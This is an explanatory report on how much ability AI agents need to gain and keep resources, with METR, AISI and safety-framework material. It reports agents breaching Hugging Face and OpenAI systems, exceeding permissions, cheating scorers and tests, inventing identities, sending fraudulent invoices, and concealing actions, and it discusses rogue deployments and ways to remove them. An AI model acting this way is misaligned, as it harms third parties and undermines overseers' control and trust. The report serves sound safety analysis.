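Agents also used the board to protect their work from interruptions. The test software sometimes reset an agent to an earlier state, which wiped its recent memory but left its messages on the board, so agents started storing copies of their notes there. They developed rules for reserving shared files and vetoing one another's plans. A few began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted in another's name.

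This organisation was fairly clumsy. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another wrongly predicted when the next resets would come and persuaded several agents to hurry.

Recovering part of the scorer's command is the best example of something a lone agent could not have done. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch it run. Several agents left behind small programs that would report to the board when scoring began. Many attempts failed, but on 11 July an agent helped by at least half a dozen others sent back the beginning of the command. Later agents used this in their own experiments. Some agents gave up their remaining chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group, occasionally after a lot of pressure from the others.

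### The attack and how it ended

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to find information about the scorer. This finding corrected the first accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), which said the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, many also hoped to find solutions or records of earlier tests, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents.

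On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that let it read files on one of the company's servers. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands there. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 took part in all. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

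The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a single server. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. But objections like these rarely changed what the group did. None of the agents told a human, and the investigators' search found at most six that had considered doing so.

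Most of the attack stopped early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents ended at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

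On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared software store during their break-ins. They used it to regain administrator access to the store without having to discover the original way in. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model.

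Hugging Face's defenders also used AI. The company first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to the open model GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

### Limits of the investigation

The three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have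 noticed if it had.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they said that, except where marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents are still missing.

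Nobody has published a test of how far the same number of agents would have got without the board, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on required capability. OpenAI wrote that sharing took the agents well beyond what any one of them might achieve. Wijk and colleagues agreed that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's results, but they did not know how difficult those results were. They also found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. A single agent found both the credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers, so the attack may have depended less on the number of agents than the figure of 700 suggests.

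### Whether the incident was a step towards takeover

Cotra, one of the investigators, found the incident much worse than she had expected. Six months earlier, in a typical known case of cheating, a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. She wrote that, compared with those cases, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She was thinking mainly of what the agents were inclined to do: how many of them cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how willing they were to deceive. She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, the first step in her chain to a takeover.

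Several others were just as worried. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was struck by the cooperation and thinks AI systems may be better at cooperating than people. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the incident the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a human did it. The writer Dwarkesh Patel noted that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting hidden deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, although he doubted there was one.

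Critics think the main failure was human. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that describing models as having intentions lets the company avoid responsibility. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that should be expected in complicated, tightly connected systems.

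Plenty of evidence supports this view. The agents OpenAI wanted to keep apart all used the same software store. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to the agents' improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the agents' reasoning for these tests, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, models were less than a hundredth as likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

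The agents' behaviour also fits the fairly narrow aim of passing a test. Nearly everything they did served that aim, at least indirectly. They put a lot of effort into deceiving the scorer but very little into hiding from people. The agent that had handed out so many assignments seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the test. None of the evidence shows an agent with an aim that would have outlasted the test.

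Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not how more than a thousand of them divided up work and continued one another's projects. An attacker can also target a badly run company instead of a well-run one. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, but it takes the behaviour seriously. It describes an earlier case in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated one of its administrators. The incident at Hugging Face was therefore not the only time agents found a place to share information without permission.

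The project could also continue without each agent having a lasting aim, because when one agent's budget ran out, others still had its notes. Persistence is therefore a property of the group as well as its members, and a safety test that examines one agent at a time could miss the group's persistence.

It is less clear that a message board could keep agents working towards an aim they did not already share. Most newcomers had an impossible task of their own, so they had a reason to join as soon as they read the messages. Some agents showed signs of drift. One observed that its group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, and another put aside its doubts about an unauthorised action when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. But these agents were in the same test and had similar tasks. An agent with an ordinary job, such as checking insurance claims, might have read the same board and ignored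 it.

Nobody knows how many more jumps a takeover would require, so "more than 50%" is best read as an expression of Cotra's alarm. Her point about the direction of change is much stronger, because cooperation on this scale had not appeared in earlier public cases and companies have commercial reasons to develop it further. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes the incident as a distorted version of what AI companies are trying to build, namely agents that organise themselves and work for long periods without human help. OpenAI can probably train away some of the dangerous behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, which it released two months later, never went outside its authorised target in the company's new test.

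### Discovering a method and following it

Sharing can greatly reduce the ability that each member of a group needs. Suppose that an attack requires m separate discoveries, that each of N agents has a chance p of making any particular one, and that all the chances are independent. If the agents are isolated, one of them has to make every discovery itself. The chance that at least one agent does so is

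1 − (1 − p^m)^N

If they share everything, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, so its chance is

(1 − (1 − p)^N)^m

Suppose a task requires five discoveries, and each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of making each one. The chance that any agent makes all five alone is about one in 14 million, but if the agents share their discoveries, the chance that they make all five between them is 99.6%.

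The real advantage is probably much smaller. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so their chances of making a discovery are not independent. An agent also has to recognise that a message is true and useful. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent made two of the main discoveries, which suggests that they weren't one-in-a-hundred chances. Sharing also doesn't help if an essential discovery is beyond the model's ability.

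However, agents may need less ability to use a discovery than to make it. Hundreds of agents were exploiting the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers within hours of its discovery. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced a method that the internal model had developed. A group might therefore need only a few very capable agents to find methods, and could leave the rest of the work to cheaper, weaker ones. No one has shown how much weaker they could be, because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the best models available in July 2026.

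For the same reason, the incident is poor evidence that modest ability is enough to cause a catastrophe. The agents found several flaws that the software's makers didn't know about and combined them in ways that would have challenged skilled human hackers. They also worked in a field where an agent can usually tell within minutes whether something has worked. The one question they couldn't check was how the scorer judged them, and more than a thousand agents failed to correct a mistake about it that made the whole attack pointless. A plan to seize power would involve many questions that agents couldn't check. The known damage was mostly stolen data and credentials and the cost of rebuilding systems, which is far less than a catastrophe by any definition in use.

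The agents' knowledge also went out of date quickly. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one of the remaining agents tried a saved one, found that it no longer worked, and posted a message telling the others. OpenAI reported the flaws in the software store to its maker, which produced fixes. A group that relies on shared discoveries needs new ones whenever defenders cancel credentials or fix flaws, and each time at least one member has to be capable enough to find them.

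## How hard it is to get and keep resources

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access in less than 13 hours and lost it about two days later. They needed only a few unrepaired flaws to get in, but to stay they would have had to keep their access through every search by people who knew something was wrong. If a system needs computers, money or accounts for months, keeping them may require abilities that getting them does not.

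### METR's study of rogue deployments

METR studied both parts in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how their staff used and supervised AI. METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment inside one of these companies, and how much effort the company would need to remove it.

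METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

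Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model through a particular account. The account had run out of credit, so Opus searched online for a free model and used that instead, reasoning that the scorer would check only the output. An agent with a limited budget has an obvious use for extra computing power, but only until the task is done. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

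### The missing abilities

The agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. Some disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous, and others gave incoherent explanations.

These weaknesses matter more for keeping a foothold than for getting one. Starting a program on a company's servers takes several technical steps, and an agent that gets one wrong usually sees an error message and can try again. A deployment that has to last for weeks also leaves bills, access logs and network records, which must all fit the same innocent explanation if somebody investigates. An agent that leaves a suspicious bill gets no error message and may learn of the mistake only when it loses access, so it has little chance to improve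 by trial and error.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months because the models' capabilities were advancing quickly. AI companies are also trying hard to make their agents better at planning and at noticing their own failures, since customers want both. But 80,000 Hours notes that nobody knows whether scaling up current training methods will be enough to produce good strategic judgment.

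Later evidence only partly supports the forecast. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the length of tasks models can complete would have grown more than fivefold since March. However, Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of that update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The measure is also based mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so stealth may have improved more slowly. The agents in OpenAI's tests in July had a much bigger foothold inside the company than METR had described in the spring, but nobody had yet made a determined effort to remove them.

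### The limits of a voluntary study

Any company could leave the study without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It objected to few removals, avoided comparing companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment.

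The companies could not veto the public report, though. Anthropic had a veto over the October review of its risk assessment, but Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for later reviews.

These limits weaken METR's reassuring conclusion, that no deployment could have been very robust, more than its conclusion that agents could start small ones. The first depends more heavily on the companies having told METR everything relevant. If what they disclosed already shows that agents could start small deployments, further disclosures would be unlikely to show that they couldn't. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

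### Computing power

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, compares computing power to food because an agent can't do anything without it. The paper treats access to resources as a hard constraint on an agent, which gives whoever controls the supply some leverage over the agent.

METR found that agents inside AI companies could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for had access to. They could also set up machines to run more agents and hide them from casual oversight. According to 80,000 Hours, the way employees normally start long jobs might let an agent obtain enough computing power for about one copy of a leading model.

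One copy is far fewer than the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's argument. A larger deployment would need computers that other people were waiting to use, and somebody would probably notice if a thousand chips became unavailable. The system would also need its own weights to run copies of itself. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights, so the system would have to deceive or persuade someone as well as find a technical route. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

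The replication tests show that agents can take over poorly defended machines outside AI companies. It is still unknown whether agents could find enough powerful machines and keep them once the owners noticed.

### Money

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what it would take for an agent to pay its own way. Over any period, it needs

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

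Failed attempts can easily be the largest cost. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, one of the best agents completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Such an agent would be paid for one job in 40, so each attempt would have to cost less than a fortieth of the fee, or $5 for a $200 job. Cheap models might meet that limit in theory, since Qu and colleagues mention one that costs about $1 an hour to run. But an agent that disappointed 39 out of 40 customers would probably lose its account before serving many customers.

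In one reported success, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would just have covered a week's running costs at $1 an hour, or $168. But Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

AI agents earned no money in two 2026 tests. In METR's study, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours. They spent a total of about $2,800 on model use and $360 on purchases, or around $150 a day per agent.

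Some of the seven agents turned to spam and fraud. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it began sending strangers invoices for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Most of the agents spent most of their time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

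Bottleneck Labs voided the $12,431 in invoices, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. If they had paid 1% of the total, Qwen would have made $124, less than the average agent's costs for a day. At 10%, it would have made a good profit, at least until the payment company closed the account. Three or four days is also a short time to start a business, and many people would have earned nothing either. The tests are good evidence that agents don't yet make money easily, but weaker evidence about what one could earn in a year.

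### Cryptocurrency

A system with no legal identity will find it hard to open a bank account, but it can hold cryptocurrency without one. Anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend the money, and some companies that supply AI models and servers already accept it. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that evaluators should therefore treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself. They consider the ability to acquire it almost the same as the ability to acquire resources in general, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services.

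The argument rests on three features of cryptocurrency. No bank stands between the payer and the recipient, so usually nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment. Accounts have addresses instead of names. Smart contracts, programs that release a payment automatically when certain conditions are met, let strangers do business without trusting each other.

A cryptocurrency wallet is a form of access rather than ability. It makes money easier to receive and harder for others to seize, but it does not make its holder better at earning it. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' test could send invoices and collect payments, but they had no customers.

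The authorities still have some control. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money and companies that hold customers' keys can demand proof of identity. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. Marino and Juels point out that an agent could look for providers with weak controls. They also acknowledge that most transactions are visible to everyone and that investigators have used this record to identify people.

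Irreversible payments are also dangerous for a careless agent. One agent sent somebody $450,000 worth of cryptocurrency tokens instead of the intended $100. Another lost $100,000 when an attacker secretly gave it a command. A human with a bank account might have recovered the money.

Agents have sometimes gone after cryptocurrency without being asked. Marino and Juels describe an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. In October, an OpenAI research model took test Ethereum tokens to finish a programming task (Dent, 2026, *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*). Test tokens normally have no market value, so the OpenAI case is evidence that agents will take what a task seems to require, but it is little help in judging whether they could finance themselves.

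### Accounts and identity

Qu and colleagues regard dependence on a single account as the main weakness of an agent that pays its own costs but hasn't spread. If the company that hosts it closes the account, the agent stops, however much money it has.

Agents can already create simple online identities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI ran the same hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to support the change. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

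An identity can also outlast the agent that created it. One agent left public instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the earlier incident on a German-language wiki, according to a report quoted by Techdirt, agents registered a name that looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

These identities worked on websites that require very little proof of identity. A bank, or a company that rents out large computing clusters, may require documents, a credit history and a conversation with someone who can be held responsible. None of these incidents shows an agent getting past such checks. The accounts were easy to remove once people knew about them, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, helped AISI clean up what the agents had left behind.

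### Human helpers

One willing person could supply most of what an AI system lacks. A helper has a legal identity and perhaps a bank account, and can sign a lease and plug in a computer. But the helper can also ask questions, make mistakes, demand more money or call the police.

The agent in AISI's test tried to get help by deception. It researched the software project's maintainers and used its invented supporters to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent files and messages to other people to try to get them or their AI programming tools to run the contents. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful. An agent that could approach thousands of projects would eventually reach someone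 less careful.

Getting one person to approve a file is much easier than managing a group of people for months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a shop in San Francisco with human employees. According to 80,000 Hours, it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. The employees were paid, their work was legal, and they knew their employer was an AI system. An agent running a secret operation would have to avoid such mistakes and also keep its helpers quiet.

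Marino and Juels worry that smart contracts will make recruitment easier, because a helper who is sure of payment has less reason to care who is paying. These contracts are best suited to jobs that a program can verify, such as delivering a stolen password. They are less useful for a job like guarding a warehouse for a year, because someone has to check the work in person.

### Removing a system early and late

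The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, an alert about unusual data transfers led staff to one of the agents, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agents lost everything this quickly because AISI owned the computers and could turn them off.

An AI system is harder to remove when nobody knows whose it is. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to find out who was behind the attack, since that would affect how other countries responded. Even when the source is known, officials may not agree that it is time to act. *Strengthening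 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if a system controls significant resources before anyone detects it.

An AI system is much harder to remove completely when it has many copies. Suppose a search has a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others. It would remove all of 100 copies only about 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 almost never. If no copies spread in the meantime, a second search would raise the chance of clearing all 1,000 to about 90%. But if the first search missed some copies because they were on machines the searchers couldn't reach, the second would miss them too, and those copies could spread again.

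*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe.

The most drastic option for countering a rogue AI is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. This might still not work, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold. The pulses could also badly damage the power grid that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

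The second measure is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If they shut those servers down, most names would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it. People would still have to find and delete the copies of the AI system afterwards, and organise that work without the internet.

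Vermeer thinks the third measure, fighting the system with other AI, is relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. One kind of program would spread through infected machines and use up their computing power, and another would hunt for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Defenders could run the hunter in whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only the computing power it had stolen. But to beat a capable opponent, the hunter would need so much independence that it might itself be hard to control.

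Vermeer's study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and assumes a system that can survive without human maintenance, which is well beyond what current systems can do. It therefore doesn't show that people could never remove a rogue system, but it does show how quickly the disruption caused by removal could grow. AISI lost some test results, whereas shutting down the internet would disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. No government would accept that much disruption to remove a population that was merely a nuisance, so a system that kept its harm modest might be safe from the strongest measures.

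### Access granted for ordinary work

Agents have so far acquired few resources on their own and kept little of what they acquired, while people have given them far more. OpenAI supplied the computers that ran tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. Somebody gave Opus 4.7 $5,000 to start with, and it could not earn a dollar in four days.

Access that an organisation grants may lower the required capability more than any access a system could win for itself, because the system needs no skill to get it and, more importantly, doesn't have to hide it. A company keeps a payroll system's access in place for years because it wants its staff paid, whereas stolen access lasts only until somebody discovers and removes it. METR found that agents were weak at stealth and at predicting an adversary's moves. An agent with legitimate access needs neither skill until it starts to misuse that access,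 and then it may need both unless the harm is quick or looks like ordinary work.

Organisations often grant AI agents more access than a task requires. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use AI agents in technology companies let them act with all of the employee's permissions, without asking for approval at each step. This is faster and involves fewer interruptions.

Giving an agent access can also lead to it gaining more. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) observes that one permitted action may create a password, a server or another agent that outlasts the task. For example, a company might let an agent rent a server for an afternoon's calculation, and the agent might keep the login details afterwards. The paper proposes that software quarantine anything an agent acquires until a separate check approves its use. An agent with permission to buy a server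 would then need separate approval to run programs on it.

How much granted access helps an AI system depends on the harm. No organisation is likely to give a system its own headquarters or chip factory, so in a takeover that needed them, the system would still have to acquire and defend them. For a large theft, authority over a bank's payments would be enough. The bank could withdraw that authority in minutes, but this would prevent the theft only if someone noticed before the money had gone.

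## How developers and evaluators decide what level of ability is dangerous

A bank can look up which permissions it has given an AI system but can only estimate the system's ability. The leading AI companies still built their safety policies around ability, partly because they test a model before they know everything customers will connect it to. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer says a risk becomes serious or new safeguards are due.

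### Thresholds based on ability alone

In 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several organisations listed nine dangerous abilities to test for: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, obtaining weapons, long-range planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness and spreading copies of itself. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. Under this rule, a developer can classify a model as highly dangerous without showing that it would try to cause harm.

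Shevlane and colleagues recognised that a model need not have every ability itself, because people or other AI systems might supply some. But their rule doesn't specify how long the model runs or what it can access, so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one imagined a chat assistant and the other an agent with the company's passwords.

Developers also can't stay below a threshold by leaving out the dangerous abilities, because customers pay for many of them. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, a system that can write better code might also write code to copy itself.

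### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" on self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can improve AI without people. Either a research agent better than any human scientist or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months, would count as showing this.

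In the same version, OpenAI lists autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, deliberately doing badly on tests, and "long-range autonomy" as subjects for research, but sets no thresholds for them. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of harmful actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it. By including it, OpenAI recognises persistence as a possible danger.

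Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. In 2025, DeepMind defined two levels for misalignment in a part of the framework it called exploratory. A model reaches the first level if it is stealthy enough and understands its situation well enough that, without added safeguards, DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reaches the second if DeepMind can't rule this out even when monitoring the model's output, including its written reasoning.

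DeepMind's two levels differ in the defences the model has to beat, so they describe more than ability. In terms of R(H; P, A, D), DeepMind specified the defences (D) but not persistence (P) or access (A). Anthropic covers access more directly in its threat model for sabotage, which combines moderate ability with extensive access.

Anthropic also has a threshold based on the rate of progress rather than on testing a model. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the company's policy since July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI's own research work rather than extra computing power or some other input.

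Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's study shows that the company already has. METR's best estimate is right at the threshold, so there is some room for doubt.

A threshold based on results accounts for the memory, tools and permissions a company's agents actually have. However, the company learns that it has reached the threshold only when the results arrive. That may be acceptable for faster research, which is only a warning of possible harm. Such a threshold would be useless for preventing a model's escape, because the company would reach it only after the model had escaped.

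### Time horizons as a measure of danger

In 2025, METR used time horizons to judge whether models could follow particular routes to catastrophe. One was automating AI research, which METR's evaluation of GPT-5 described as making AI researchers more than ten times as fast. Another was autonomous replication, which METR calls rogue replication. Both involve projects that take much longer than an afternoon, so a model that often fails at an afternoon's work would probably not succeed at either.

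In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor for both routes, partly because its affordances, architecture and training incentives had not changed in any important way. The judgment therefore depended on access as well as ability.

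The leading models now have time horizons of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 15 times METR's best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and nearly seven times the top of its range, so METR's reassurance from 2025 doesn't apply to these models.

A long time horizon doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A short horizon is good evidence that a model can't complete a long plan, but a long horizon is much weaker evidence that it can, because the plan may depend on abilities that the tests hardly measure. For example, a model might complete a week's worth of programming work and still be very bad at deciding whom to trust. In October 2026, METR's reviewers still thought that limited capability was the main reason the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low.

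METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Tests of that length can't reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon, and that difference could matter a great deal in deciding whether a model has become dangerous.

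Progress has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By November, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours. A company that had planned its safeguards around her central forecast would have needed them months before it expected to.

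Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

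METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on whether it counted runs in which the model cheated as successes or failures, so no single figure meant very much. The cheating was probably the more useful finding. Less than three weeks later, agents running on the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Naam notes that between June and October, the horizon OpenAI measured in its own research grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggested. A model could therefore pass a danger level stated in hours on METR's tasks while remaining far below it in ordinary work, so anyone who sets such a level has to specify the tasks.

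Evaluators now use more kinds of evidence. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one test of speeding up the training of a small language model, and on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it probably could not.

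A questionnaire can cover work that no test includes, but the answers come from the company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary about Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had to approve the one about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR signed off on the final text about Mythos 5.2, so the company's involvement doesn't mean the conclusions are wrong. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than what a company's researcher said in an interview.

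### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model inside Google could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, and so could not cause such harm.

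Six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's argument for about three months and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning and tests, but they could not tell whether "the AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or also included long-term memory, tools, guardrails and the software that runs the model as an agent.

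This ambiguity matters because a result for the model alone may not apply to the same model with a file of notes, or to a group of agents that share a memory, as those in OpenAI's tests did.

DeepMind was also vague about access. It said the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not say which teams would use the model or what oversight they would have. The reviewers point out that Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search, Gmail and a large cloud business. A model that can change the code in a web browser used by billions of people has very different access from one that helps a few researchers summarise papers. METR avoided part of this problem in its Frontier Risk Report by assessing agents together with the safeguards at the companies that used them.

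The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, and gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither case required stealth, because the faulty code had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed.

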